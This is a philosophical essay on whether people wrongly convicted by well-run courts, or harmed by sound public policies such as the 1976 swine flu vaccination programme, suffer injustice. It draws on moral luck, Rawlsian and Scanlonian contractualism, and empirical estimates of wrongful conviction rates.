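# Moral luck and the unfair harms of well-designed legal and political institutions

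## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Courts convict some innocent people, and public health programmes injure some of the people they treat. Part of this harm comes from malice or neglect, and better officials or better rules would prevent it. The rest would remain under any system that people could build and run. Moral, political and legal philosophers disagree about whether those who suffer this remaining harm are victims of an injustice or merely unlucky. The disagreement is sharpest for theories on which an institution is fair if everyone subject to it would agree to it, because a person the institution harms by mistake seems to have the best reason to refuse.

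In an invented case, someone robs a pharmacy at knifepoint. The pharmacist, who has no reason to lie, picks Joan Tully out of a properly run identity parade. Joan looks much like the robber, lives two streets away and spent the evening at home alone. The police follow up every lead she gives them. The prosecutor discloses everything, Joan's lawyer is able, the judge warns the jury that honest witnesses misidentify strangers, and the jurors argue for two days before they convict. The judge imposes the ordinary sentence of six years, and an appeal court finds no error. Four years later another woman confesses, giving details that only the robber could know.

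Joan has suffered a false conviction, meaning that she was convicted of a crime she did not commit. Has anyone wronged her? The pharmacist reported what she honestly believed. The jurors followed the evidence. The legislators who wrote the trial rules knew that some innocent people would go to prison under them, but they knew this was also true of every alternative except giving up punishment.

It is hard to accept that nobody wronged Joan and that her years in prison were a misfortune like a lightning strike or a hereditary disease, because a court deliberately locked her up and publicly condemned her for something she had not done. One could instead say that the state, or the citizens in whose name it acts, wronged her although no individual did. Anyone who says this has to explain how people who each acted well can together commit a wrong, and why they should go on running the courts in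 the same way afterwards.

### Moral luck and the bad luck of the victim

The phrase "moral luck" comes from an essay of that name by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher. Williams was attacking an idea he associated with Kant, that moral worth depends only on the will and so luck cannot affect it. His main example is a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who abandons people with claims on him in order to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success could justify that choice, and nobody can know in advance whether the painter will succeed. An example closer to the courts is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which is regret about one's own actions that a spectator cannot share, and people would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily.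 The judge who sentenced Joan is in much the same position on the day of the confession.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* finds this argument weak. A driver can almost never be certain that he did everything possible, so his special regret may only express reasonable doubt about his driving. If so, the regret gives no reason to think that results can change whether a choice was justified.

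The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Williams and gave the problem a clearer form. People ordinarily accept, as Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, points out, that nobody deserves blame for what lies outside their control. Yet they blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than an equally drunk driver who swerves on to an empty pavement. Moral luck is the case in which what someone properly receives praise or blame for depends on factors outside their control. Nagel distinguishes four kinds:

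- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, as with the two drunk drivers.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person has to face: a man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly had he emigrated in 1930.
- Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and capacities, such as a disposition to envy or cowardice.
- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what a person does, which is the old problem of free will.

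The moral luck that matters for fallible institutions is mostly resultant luck. It conflicts with the principle, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), that two people should not receive different moral assessments if they differ only in ways that neither controls. Suppose two judges conduct identical trials on equally strong evidence, but one defendant is guilty and the other is innocent. By this principle, both judges deserve the same assessment.

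Nagel would accept that for some cases. A driver wholly without fault has nothing to reproach himself with, so on Nagel's account his accident is not an instance of moral luck. If the driver had skipped a brake check, the death would magnify a small fault. Nagel suggests that blame in such cases is like the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome, so without fault there is no blame. But he treats large decisions under uncertainty differently. Chamberlain at Munich, and the Decembrists who led Russian troops into revolt against the tsar in 1825, staked their moral position on the result, because the result determined what they had done. Philosophers who write about official blame disagree about whether a legislator who adopts fallible trial rules is more like the faultless driver or more like Chamberlain.

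Joan's complaint does not depend on the answer. Moral luck concerns the person who acts and whom others then judge, here the judge or the legislator. Joan has had the bad luck of a victim, because an institution's error fell on her and not on her neighbour. A court did judge her, and chance had a great deal to do with the verdict, but moral luck requires that the judgment be a proper one, and the court wrongly condemned her for a robbery in which she had no part. Each kind of luck can occur without the other. A judge may deserve no blame even though the person he sentences suffers an injustice. If a judge takes a bribe to convict and happens to convict the real robber, he deserves plenty of blame although nobody innocent has gone to prison.

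### Three kinds of procedural justice

The standard vocabulary for procedures that go wrong comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) classifies procedures by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure, and whether the procedure is certain to meet it.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair, the group can have one person cut the cake and take the last piece. That person will cut equally to get as much as possible. The standard of fairness exists before the procedure, and the procedure guarantees a result that meets it. Rawls thinks such cases are rare where anything important is at stake.

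Rawls uses a criminal trial as his example of imperfect procedural justice. As in perfect procedural justice, the right outcome is defined independently of the procedure. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no feasible set of rules always produces that result, even when everyone follows them carefully.

Rawls uses a series of fair bets as his example of pure procedural justice. No division of the money is right in advance. If the bets have an expected gain of zero, the players join voluntarily and nobody cheats, any division that results is fair because of how it came about. Rawls adds that the players must actually have made the bets, so nobody can defend a division on the ground that fair gambling could have led to it.

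Joan's trial was an instance of imperfect procedural justice. Rawls calls cases like hers miscarriages of justice, in which the injustice "springs from no human fault" but from an unlucky combination of circumstances. On his view, Joan has suffered an injustice, but no one need be at fault for it. This description is reasonable, but it does not settle what she may demand or from whom.

If trials were more like bets, the courts would be easier to defend, because a fair procedure would make the result fair and Joan would have no complaint. The legal scholar John Morss takes roughly this view in *Crime Stories*. He argues against Rawls that there is no standpoint outside the trial from which to assess its verdict, so a verdict is correct if the procedure was correct. In his view, journalists and the public may look for other kinds of truth about the event, but the court's task is to establish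 a truth of its own.

This seems to fit trials badly. Rawls's fair bets are fair partly because the players chose to play, and Joan never chose to stand trial. The rules of evidence also become hard to explain. Lawyers defend a warning about eyewitnesses by saying that it helps juries avoid convicting the wrong person, which presupposes that there is a wrong person to convict. And the later confession would not show that anything was wrong with the verdict, though most people would take it as a decisive reason to release her.

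### Agreement as a test of fairness

If Joan has suffered an injustice under rules that nobody can much improve, the next question is whether the rules themselves are fair to her. Contractarians test rules by asking what people would agree to. In *Political Theory and the Criminal Law*, Matravers applies the two main contractarian traditions to punishment.

In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and, more recently, David Gauthier, people agree to cooperate for mutual advantage. Each must do better under the agreement than without cooperation, and those who start with more to offer get better terms. In Matravers's example, the hearing will include people born deaf only if both sides gain, and the terms will reflect the weaker bargaining position of the deaf. In the tradition of Kant and Rawls, people agree as equals, and the terms are supposed to cancel these bargaining advantages. For Rawls, it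 is neither just nor unjust that someone is born deaf, but the way institutions deal with that fact can be either.

Matravers thinks that both traditions can support a criminal law, for similar reasons. People will restrain themselves only if they have some assurance that others will too, and punishment supplies that assurance while also expressing condemnation of those who break the rules. But the two traditions would justify the law to Joan differently. A Hobbesian can point out that she, like everyone, has better prospects with courts than without them, though this was probably true before the robbery and may well be false by her fourth year in prison. A Kantian has to show that she would have accepted the rules as an equal, with nobody able to exploit a stronger position. Matravers also observes that on either approach the people who do worst are a special case, because the arrangements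 could have been different. An innocent prisoner is likely to be one of these people.

Rawls works out what equals would accept by imagining a meeting, the original position, at which people choose the basic principles of their society. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, so nobody knows their own class, talents, psychology or idea of a good life. They do know general facts about human societies, which would include that courts make mistakes. Each cares only about doing as well as possible for himself, but because he might turn out to be anyone, he has to consider every position. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity together with a rule that permits economic inequalities only where these most benefit the worst off. Constitutions and laws, including the rules for trials, come at later stages and must conform to those principles.

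Joan may object that she never attended any such meeting. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general point that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the usual reply, which is that the device shows what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to and creates no new obligations. On that reading, a Rawlsian cannot claim that Joan consented, only that she would endorse the rules if she reasoned from convictions she already holds and set aside what she knows about her own case. Much of the dispute is about whether it is fair to ask her to set that knowledge aside.

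To explain the choice behind the veil, Rawls compares it to maximin, a rule for decisions under uncertainty. The chooser looks at the worst outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. His illustration has three decisions and three possible circumstances, with gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
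| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which brings in at least $500 whatever happens. The rule ignores how likely each circumstance is. If the third circumstance had a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, the second decision would yield $1,255 on average and the third only $775, yet maximin would still select the third.

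Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad way to decide. He thinks it makes sense when the chooser has little or no idea of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that a person could hardly accept. The original position, he argues, has these features to a high degree. The choice of a criminal procedure has them less clearly. Four years in prison for someone else's crime is hard to accept, but so is being killed by a robber whom a more cautious court released. People choosing between trial rules may also have at least rough estimates of how often each happens. So Rawls's argument for using maximin to choose first principles does not by itself justify using it to defend fallible courts.

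T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher at Harvard, does without the veil of ignorance. According to his contractualism, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that his parties differ from Rawls's in their motive for taking account of others. Rawls's parties do so because they do not know who they are, while Scanlon's know their own circumstances but want to be able to justify themselves to others.

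Joan can therefore object as a person who goes to prison for a crime she did not commit. Her objection fails only if every alternative would give someone else a stronger one, such as a person whom a robber kills because courts have become too cautious to convict. Objections are compared one person at a time, so a small gain in safety for each of a million people does not add up to a reason that outweighs hers. It also matters how a principle imposes a burden. Someone may reject a rule that picks out its victims by race even if a lottery would burden just as many people. The strength of Joan's objection then depends a good deal on whether her burden is the prison term, which looks very heavy, or the small risk of false conviction that she shared with everyone else, which looks quite light.

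### The problem in three steps

The difficulty for contractarians comes from three claims, each plausible taken alone.

1. Error is unavoidable. A court that convicts people on evidence will sometimes convict the innocent, however rarely, and the only court sure of avoiding it is one that never convicts.
2. The people on whom the errors fall did nothing to deserve them. Joan took no gamble and broke no rule. She happened to look like a stranger.
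3. Fair institutions are supposed to be justifiable to each person who lives under them, and not only to most people or to people on average.

A utilitarian, who judges institutions by the total welfare they produce, can give up the third claim and defend the courts by pointing to the crime they prevent. Contractarians cannot give it up, because it is their reason for judging institutions by agreement rather than total welfare. If they want to keep the courts, they need a justification that holds for Joan as well, and they have to decide whether they owe it to her as she was before the robbery or as she is in her cell.

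## Why careful institutions still make mistakes, and how many

Courts cannot avoid convicting some innocent people, but the number can vary widely. People choosing the rules without knowing their own place in society would have little to fear if one prisoner in ten thousand were innocent, but good reason to hesitate if one in twenty were. The source of the errors also matters, because only errors that better officials or rules would not prevent are pure cases of the philosophical problem.

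### How honest evidence misleads

Li (2017), in *Contractualism and the Death Penalty*, borrows a distinction between errors of reasoning and errors of fact from the legal scholar A. A. S. Zuckerman. A jury makes an error of reasoning when its verdict does not follow from the evidence, and an error of fact when the verdict does follow but the defendant did not commit the crime. With enough care, courts could in principle eliminate errors of reasoning, but not errors of fact, because evidence can only make guilt probable. Li adds that trials are reasonably good at exposing liars but bad at exposing honest witnesses who are wrong.

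His main example is Ronald Cotton, whom Jennifer Thompson identified as the man who raped her in Burlington, North Carolina, in 1984. Thompson had studied her attacker's face for half an hour in dim light so she could recognise him later. The police matched her sketch to Cotton because he had a criminal record. The real rapist, Bobby Poole, looked somewhat like him but had no record, so he was not in the database. Thompson picked Cotton out at an identification parade, and a detective told her she had done well. When she saw Poole at a retrial, she did not recognise him, and Cotton was convicted again. He had spent eleven years in prison by the time DNA from the original evidence matched Poole.

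This conviction was partly avoidable, even though it rested on an honest witness. Nobody could have made Thompson's memory reliable, and psychologists have found that when the culprit is absent from an identity parade, witnesses tend to pick the person who looks most like him. But the detective could easily have kept quiet, and Li thinks his remark fixed Thompson's attention on the wrong man.

Li thinks murder trials are even more prone to error, because the victim, who knew most about the crime, cannot testify. Juries also have to judge the defendant's state of mind. Li cites Charles Black's point that some legal tests for this, such as whether the killer had an "abandoned and malignant heart", draw no real distinction. In some cases these tests have no definite answer, so a jury can hardly get them wrong.

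### Trading one error for another

A court can respond to unreliable evidence by demanding more of it. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which may mean 90, 95 or 99 per cent confidence (Kolber 2018, *Punishment and Moral Risk*). A stricter standard protects innocent defendants who face fairly strong evidence, but it also protects guilty defendants who face equally strong evidence, because the court cannot tell the two groups apart.

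Suppose 1,000 people stand trial and 900 are guilty. Under standard A, juries convict 90 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent. Under the stricter standard B, they convict 70 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent.

| | Standard A | Standard B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 810 | 630 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 90 | 270 |
| Innocent people convicted | 5 | 1 |
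| Innocent people acquitted | 95 | 99 |

Moving from A to B spares 4 innocent people and frees 180 more guilty ones, or 45 for each innocent person spared. Convicting nobody would spare the last innocent person but free the remaining 630 guilty people.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this is a rule about the numbers of errors, it does not settle how strict the court in the example should be, though lawyers often quote it as though it could. Standard A lets 90 guilty people go and convicts 5 innocent ones, a ratio of 18 to 1. Standard B has a ratio of 270 to 1. Both standards meet a minimum of ten to one, and so would convicting nobody. If ten to one were instead an exact target, a court using standard A would have to become less strict and convict more innocent people to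 hit it, which can hardly be what Blackstone wanted.

The ratio is more useful as a weight, with one false conviction counting as much as ten false acquittals. The errors under standard A then add up to 90 + (10 × 5) = 140, and those under standard B to 270 + (10 × 1) = 280. Standard A is better unless a false conviction is more than 45 times as bad as a false acquittal. But Blackstone gave no argument here for choosing ten rather than five or fifty, and the right figure presumably depends on the punishment and on what guilty people do after an acquittal. Some philosophers also deny that the two errors belong on a single scale, because they think people have a right to a certain degree of accuracy.

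The relative harm of false convictions and false acquittals implies a threshold of confidence for convicting. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the expected harm of convicting is 10 × (1 − *p*) and the expected harm of acquitting is *p*. Convicting has the lower expected harm when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

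A court that used this threshold would not necessarily make ten false acquittals for every false conviction. Kolber, following the psychologist Michael DeKay, warns that the ratio of errors also depends on who comes to trial and how strong the evidence against them tends to be. Suppose juries keep using standard A with the same error rates, but the police become careless and only 500 of the 1,000 defendants are guilty. Now 50 guilty people go free and 25 innocent people go to prison, so the ratio falls from 18:1 to 2:1.

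The same arithmetic affects the rate of false conviction, which is the share of convicted people who are innocent. Under standard A an innocent defendant always has a 5 per cent chance of conviction, but the rate of false conviction is 5 in 815, or 0.6 per cent, when the police are careful, and 25 in 475, or 5.3 per cent, when they are careless. Someone who wants to know how safe the courts are for her would need to know both an innocent defendant's chance of conviction and the rate of false conviction, along with her own chance of being charged. Researchers have tried to measure only the rate of false conviction, and even that has proved very hard.

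### Estimates of the rate

False convictions are hard to count because courts do not know that a conviction is false when they make it. In a 2006 Supreme Court opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia nevertheless put the American error rate at 0.027 per cent. His figure came from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) call this claim silly because it assumes that someone has already discovered every false conviction.

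Gross and colleagues studied death sentences, which people search hard for mistakes. Death sentences made up less than a tenth of 1 per cent of American prison sentences, but about 12 per cent of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the attention that lawyers and judges give to anyone who might be executed.

Their study covered the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated. That figure understates the share who were innocent, for two reasons. Many of the prisoners had been sentenced only recently, and exoneration took ten years on average. Another 2,675 had been moved from death row to a prison sentence, usually life, after which lawyers mostly stop looking for evidence of innocence. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were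 about one-eighth as likely to be exonerated as those who still were.

So the researchers asked what share of prisoners would eventually be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study at different times. They calculated exonerations at each point as a share of the prisoners still on death row, then combined these shares. Suppose 100 people arrive on death row. In the first year the courts exonerate one and move 49 to ordinary prisons, and in the second year they exonerate one of the 50 who remain. The crude rate is 2 per cent. The survival estimate is higher, at 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3 per cent, because of the assumption that the 49 who left would otherwise have fared like those who stayed.

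With the real data, the estimate reached 4.1 per cent at 21.4 years after conviction (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2 per cent). If that rate is right, about 300 of the 7,482 were innocent, well over twice the number exonerated by 2004.

The assumption about people who leave death row is doubtful, as Gross and colleagues recognise. Prisoners who were executed were probably less likely to be innocent than those who stayed on death row. Those resentenced to lesser punishments were probably more likely to be innocent, because judges and governors who doubt a conviction often remove the death sentence. When the researchers assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that the resentenced ones would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, their estimate was 4.4 per cent. The factor of two is a guess, though a factor of 1.77 is enough to give the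 original estimate.

Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate falls to 3.7 per cent, and if a fifth were guilty, it falls to 3.3 per cent. But the calculation also rests on the assumption that every innocent person who stays under threat for 21.4 years is exonerated, which is surely too optimistic and pushes the estimate down. Gross and colleagues conclude that 4.1 per cent is conservative, which seems right for the cases they studied.

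In *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) used old forensic evidence from Virginia rather than relying on exonerations. The state had destroyed almost all such evidence, but a laboratory analyst named Mary Jane Burton, and the people she trained, had attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. The laboratory assigned cases to analysts at random, so these files provide a nearly unbiased sample of murder and sexual assault convictions from 1973 to 1987. The state tested the material whether or not the prisoner claimed to be innocent.

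DNA testing gave a usable result in 231 of the 430 convictions that involved a sexual assault. In 29 of these, or 12.6 per cent, the DNA came from someone other than the convicted person and the circumstances supported a claim of innocence. Correcting for the kinds of case in which testing tended to fail lowered the estimate to 11.6 per cent.

A DNA mismatch does not prove innocence. After reading the courthouse records, Walsh and colleagues stopped counting 14 convictions that they had earlier classed as probably wrongful. In one, a codefendant had testified that both men took part in the rape, and a urologist had said that the defendant might have been impotent at the time, which would explain why he left no DNA. The researchers still counted seven other convictions whose records they could not find. They accept that their estimate of 11.6 per cent may be an upper bound. The estimate is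 also based on convictions by courts that had no DNA testing, in a type of case where such testing now prevents many mistakes.

Published estimates of the wrongful conviction rate made by other methods range from Scalia's 0.027 per cent to 37.7 per cent, according to Walsh and colleagues, and the most widely accepted fall between 1 and 5 per cent. In *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate*, the legal scholar Paul Cassell disputes the conventional view that at least 1 per cent of convictions for violent crime are false, and builds his own estimate by combining separate components of the rate.

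Some of this disagreement is about which convictions to count. About 95 per cent of American felony convictions follow a plea bargain, usually in a routine hearing where nobody presents evidence. Almost none of the death sentences followed one, and Gross and colleagues say that their figure does not generalise to other crimes. They suspect that murder cases produce more false convictions than other felonies, because the police pursue weak cases when someone has died. So one can accept a false conviction rate of 4 per cent for death sentences and still agree with Cassell that the rate for all felonies is lower. It is uncertain how much lower, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, and hardly anyone checks their cases afterwards.

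### Why known exonerations are too few

The National Registry of Exonerations, a database run by three American universities, records people officially cleared after new evidence of innocence emerged. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry holds 3,797 cases since 1989 and warns against treating such totals as a measure of how often courts make mistakes.

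The National Registry of Exonerations recorded 97 exonerations in 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to its report on that year, excerpted in The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). That figure will rise as the Registry learns of more cases. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave 147 for the previous year, and the Registry has since learned of eleven more.

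We could learn little about how accurate courts were in 2025 even from a final total of exonerations, because it would include convictions from earlier decades. Subramanyam Vedam, exonerated that year, was first convicted of murder by a Pennsylvania jury in 1983 and spent more than forty years in prison. Annual totals also jump when someone uncovers a batch of related errors. In Houston, prosecutors found that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory reported that the substances were not illegal drugs. Courts eventually cleared nearly 140 of them. Where no laboratory tests the substance after a guilty plea, the same mistake would go undetected.

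Appeals miss many errors. American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the rules, and seldom reconsider whether the jury was right. Toglia and colleagues describe a review of the first 200 people exonerated by DNA evidence, which found that only 14 per cent had earlier obtained any relief on appeal. The courts let the other convictions stand, often because they thought the evidence of guilt was overwhelming or the errors were harmless. DNA has played a part in only about one in six American exonerations, since for most crimes there is nothing to test.

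The number of errors discovered therefore depends a great deal on who is looking for them. In England and Wales, a public body called the Criminal Cases Review Commission has been able to send doubtful convictions back to the appeal courts since the 1990s. It referred 260 of the 420 wrongful convictions on record there since 1970. Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026), in *European exonerations*, found that no such body had taken part in 132 of 144 exonerations across Europe. The European total may be small because European courts make fewer mistakes, or because few people are looking for them.

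### Rules and forecasts

Errors of the same two kinds arise outside the courts. Legislators cannot examine every case in advance, so they write general rules, which also apply to some people they were not meant for. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose covers. A minimum voting age of 18 is both, because it excludes some well-informed 16-year-olds and admits some ill-informed 40-year-olds.

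The harm is greater when the rule ends a career. For decades the United States barred airline pilots from flying after age 60, and in 2007 Congress raised the limit to 65. Suppose that 1,000 pilots reach such a limit and 50 of them have become unsafe. The rule grounds all 1,000, including 950 who could still fly safely. Individual medical tests would also make mistakes. If they detected 80 per cent of the unsafe pilots and wrongly failed 10 per cent of the safe ones, they would ground 95 safe pilots and leave 10 unsafe ones flying. Replacing the age limit with these tests would spare 855 safe pilots but put passengers at some additional risk.

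Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how dangerous the 10 pilots are and how well the test works outside a laboratory. Probably no test for voting is worth having, because the officials who ran it could use it to exclude their opponents. A fixed age at least leaves them no discretion. So a legislature can have good reasons to keep a rule that it knows will treat some people in a way the rule's purpose does not justify.

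Policies also go wrong because they depend on forecasts. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of an influenza virus related to one found in pigs, and tests showed that the virus had spread to other recruits. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole American population, and injections began on 1 October. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme, but the feared pandemic never came.

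Officials stopped the vaccinations because doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. It can cause paralysis, and although most patients recover, some die or remain disabled. Investigators at the federal Centers for Disease Control later counted 532 people who had developed the syndrome after vaccination. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway, so the investigators compared them with unvaccinated people. They estimated just under one additional case for every 100,000 adults vaccinated, which suggests roughly 400 across the programme. A DNA test can sometimes clear a prisoner, but in most of the 532 cases nobody could establish whether the vaccine was responsible.

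The injuries alone do not show that the decision was bad. If there was a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, the expected toll was 10,000 deaths, and a vaccine that prevented even a fraction of them would have been worth some risk. Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the danger, because a trial with 5,000 volunteers has only about a 5 per cent chance of including even one case of a harm that affects one person in 100,000.

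But officials might have avoided some of the harm. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in 1978. They criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as one decision, when they could have stockpiled it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Supporters of immediate vaccination had argued that influenza might spread faster than anyone could distribute a stockpile. That worry was reasonable in March but weaker by October, after a southern hemisphere winter with no sign of the virus.

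### How much of the error is unavoidable

Many known false convictions also had avoidable causes. Levy (2026), in *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'*, quotes the Registry's finding of official misconduct in 70 (72 per cent) of the 2025 exonerations. Officials had failed to disclose evidence that helped the defence in 55 cases, tampered with witnesses in 42 and committed perjury in 30, and many cases involved more than one of these. In several Illinois cases, Chicago detectives had used violence to obtain false confessions. Six men suffered in this way, and the wrong done to them needs no philosophical explanation.

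Honest errors are probably more common among undiscovered false convictions than among exonerations, so misconduct probably occurs in fewer than 72 per cent of all false convictions. A hidden document or a bribed witness gives a defence lawyer something to find and a ground for appeal. An honest misidentification usually leaves no such evidence, and Joan Tully would still be in prison if the real robber had kept quiet. Recorded misconduct also varies by country. Toglia and colleagues report it in 28 per cent of the cases from England and Wales and in none of the 15 from the Netherlands, where false confessions are the most frequent cause. They caution that the Dutch figure may reflect the small number of cases or limited public reporting.

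The state could prevent other errors by spending more. A stricter standard of proof spares innocent people only by freeing guilty ones, but better evidence can help courts tell the two groups apart. Suppose that more thorough investigation allowed the courts in the earlier example to convict 90 per cent of the guilty and only 1 per cent of the innocent. This would spare the same 4 people as standard B without freeing any more of the guilty. If it cost £1 million for the 1,000 cases, the state would pay £250,000 for each person spared. The state may be justified in not spending the money, since it could save more lives in a hospital, but those 4 convictions would still be avoidable.

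Even a state that spent generously would run out of ways to prevent mistakes. DNA testing is the largest recent advance in identifying criminals, but Gross and colleagues point out that it produced only 18 of the 142 death row exonerations between 1973 and their study. It is mainly useful in rape cases and seldom shows who fired a gun. Better identification procedures and honest detectives would reduce the number of cases like Cotton's, but some sincere, confident witnesses would still be wrong.

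## The view that people would agree in advance to fallible institutions

Rawls thinks people would accept institutions they knew to be fallible, because the alternative is to do without them. The steps of this argument all appear in his writing on punishment, emergency laws and majority rule, though he never sets them out in one place for a case like Joan's.

### From the need for courts to their victims

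Like Matravers, Rawls thinks that people need penalties to assure them that others will obey the law. He thinks even people who share a sense of justice need this assurance. If income tax were voluntary, each taxpayer might suspect that others were paying too little and find excuses for doing the same, until the scheme collapsed. Penalties prevent this, even if officials seldom have to impose them.

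Penalties also have disadvantages, since people have to pay for the police and the courts and run a risk that officials will wrongly interfere with their freedom. Rawls holds that it is rational to set up a coercive authority only if these disadvantages are smaller than the loss of freedom that instability would cause. No court is infallible, so some risk always remains. But people who do not know their own place in society could turn out to be among those the courts protect or those they harm, and they would accept the risk if the protection is worth it. Joan's conviction is unjust, since she robbed nobody, but it came from an arrangement that she too would have accepted.

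In the same passage Rawls writes that a person who obeys the rules "need never fear an infringement of his liberty". He presumably means that clear public rules let people plan their lives. Taken literally, the sentence is false, as Joan's case shows. It also conflicts with his having just asked people to weigh the risk of wrongful interference.

Rawls extends the argument beyond honest error. Suppose that rival religious sects are arming for civil war and the legislature bans firearms. Under the new law, a court may convict householders if the police find weapons in their homes, unless they can show that someone else put them there. Knowing nothing about the weapons and taking reasonable care is no defense. This is strict liability, meaning conviction without proof of fault, and some blameless people will be unable to prove that someone else hid the guns. Rawls thinks citizens might still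 accept the law as the lesser of two evils, because civil war threatens their freedom more. He adds that the penalties must not be too severe, and he considers imprisonment drastic.

In this example people give up some freedom to protect the rest, but Rawls does not let them give up basic liberties for money. On a strict reading, the state that declined to spend £250,000 to spare each innocent defendant, because the money would do more good elsewhere, would therefore have acted wrongly. Few people would accept this without some limit on how much the state must spend.

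Rawls makes a similar argument about legislatures. A constitution, like a trial, is an imperfect procedure, and majorities will sometimes pass unjust laws out of ignorance or self-interest. Free people would agree to majority rule anyway, because no workable procedure would always decide in their favour and having one is better than having none. So in a nearly just society citizens normally have a duty to comply even with unjust laws, though they can go on thinking that the majority was wrong.

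The duty holds only if the burden of unjust laws falls more or less evenly on different groups over time, so Rawls doubts that it binds minorities who have suffered injustice for years. The hardship must also not be too heavy in any particular case, and nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties.

These limits make it hard to extend the argument to Joan. A badly designed tax costs each taxpayer a little, and most of them will gain from some other mistake. Joan received a six-year prison sentence because of the system's imperfections. Rawls would not expect her to put up with a statute that singled her out for such a sentence. He could answer that the rules of her trial deny nobody a basic liberty, and that she lost hers only because they produced the wrong result in her case. That is a fair defence of the rules, but it does not show that she has a duty to serve the sentence.

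Perhaps the argument needs to show only that the jailer may hold her. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, examines the idea that a good enough procedure makes all its results legitimate, including the mistaken ones. He uses "legitimacy" to mean permission to use political power, which does not imply that anyone has to obey. He quotes the philosopher David Estlund, who defends the idea by arguing that if a mistaken verdict had no authority, jailers would have to decide for themselves which prisoners were guilty.

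Estlund requires only that a procedure do better than chance, and Monaghan thinks this is far too little. He imagines a barista who decides what each customer wants by flipping a coin that gives the right answer 50.01 per cent of the time. Nobody would say that the barista knows what the customers want, and a court that was no more reliable would have little authority when it made mistakes. Monaghan also thinks results are illegitimate when they come from predictable failures, as when a procedure is badly suited to the case or works from unsuitable material. A conviction based on an identity parade at which a detective had encouraged the witness would probably fail this test, but Joan's would probably pass. If it does, her jailer acts permissibly in locking the door, though she might do nothing wrong by trying to get out.

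### Whether cautious people would accept punishment

Rawls's parties choose their first principles by looking at the worst position each option allows. Course notes from Pomona College record a student's question about how people trying to avoid the worst outcome could accept punishment, since prison is one of the worst outcomes in any society.

The lecturer replies that Rawls does not confront the question, because he assumes that everyone will obey the rules. Rawls does assume this when he argues for his first principles, but he also says that even an ideal theory needs some account of penalties, as the tax example shows. Universal obedience would not protect the innocent from conviction either, since every conviction would be false if nobody broke the law.

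A better answer is that innocent prisoners may not be the worst off. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, 5,000 are eventually murdered if there are no courts. With courts, 500 are murdered and 20 innocent people spend years in prison. Murder victims are the worst off either way, so simple maximin ranks the two arrangements equally. Rawls breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. The 500 worst off are murdered in both cases, but the 501st is an innocent prisoner if the town has courts and a murder victim if it doesn't. Rawls's rule therefore favours courts, provided that murder is worse than false imprisonment.

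The rule may have a different result for capital punishment. An innocent person whom the state executes loses her life, as a murder victim does, and is also publicly condemned. If that makes her the worst off of all, the rule forbids executions no matter how many murders they would prevent.

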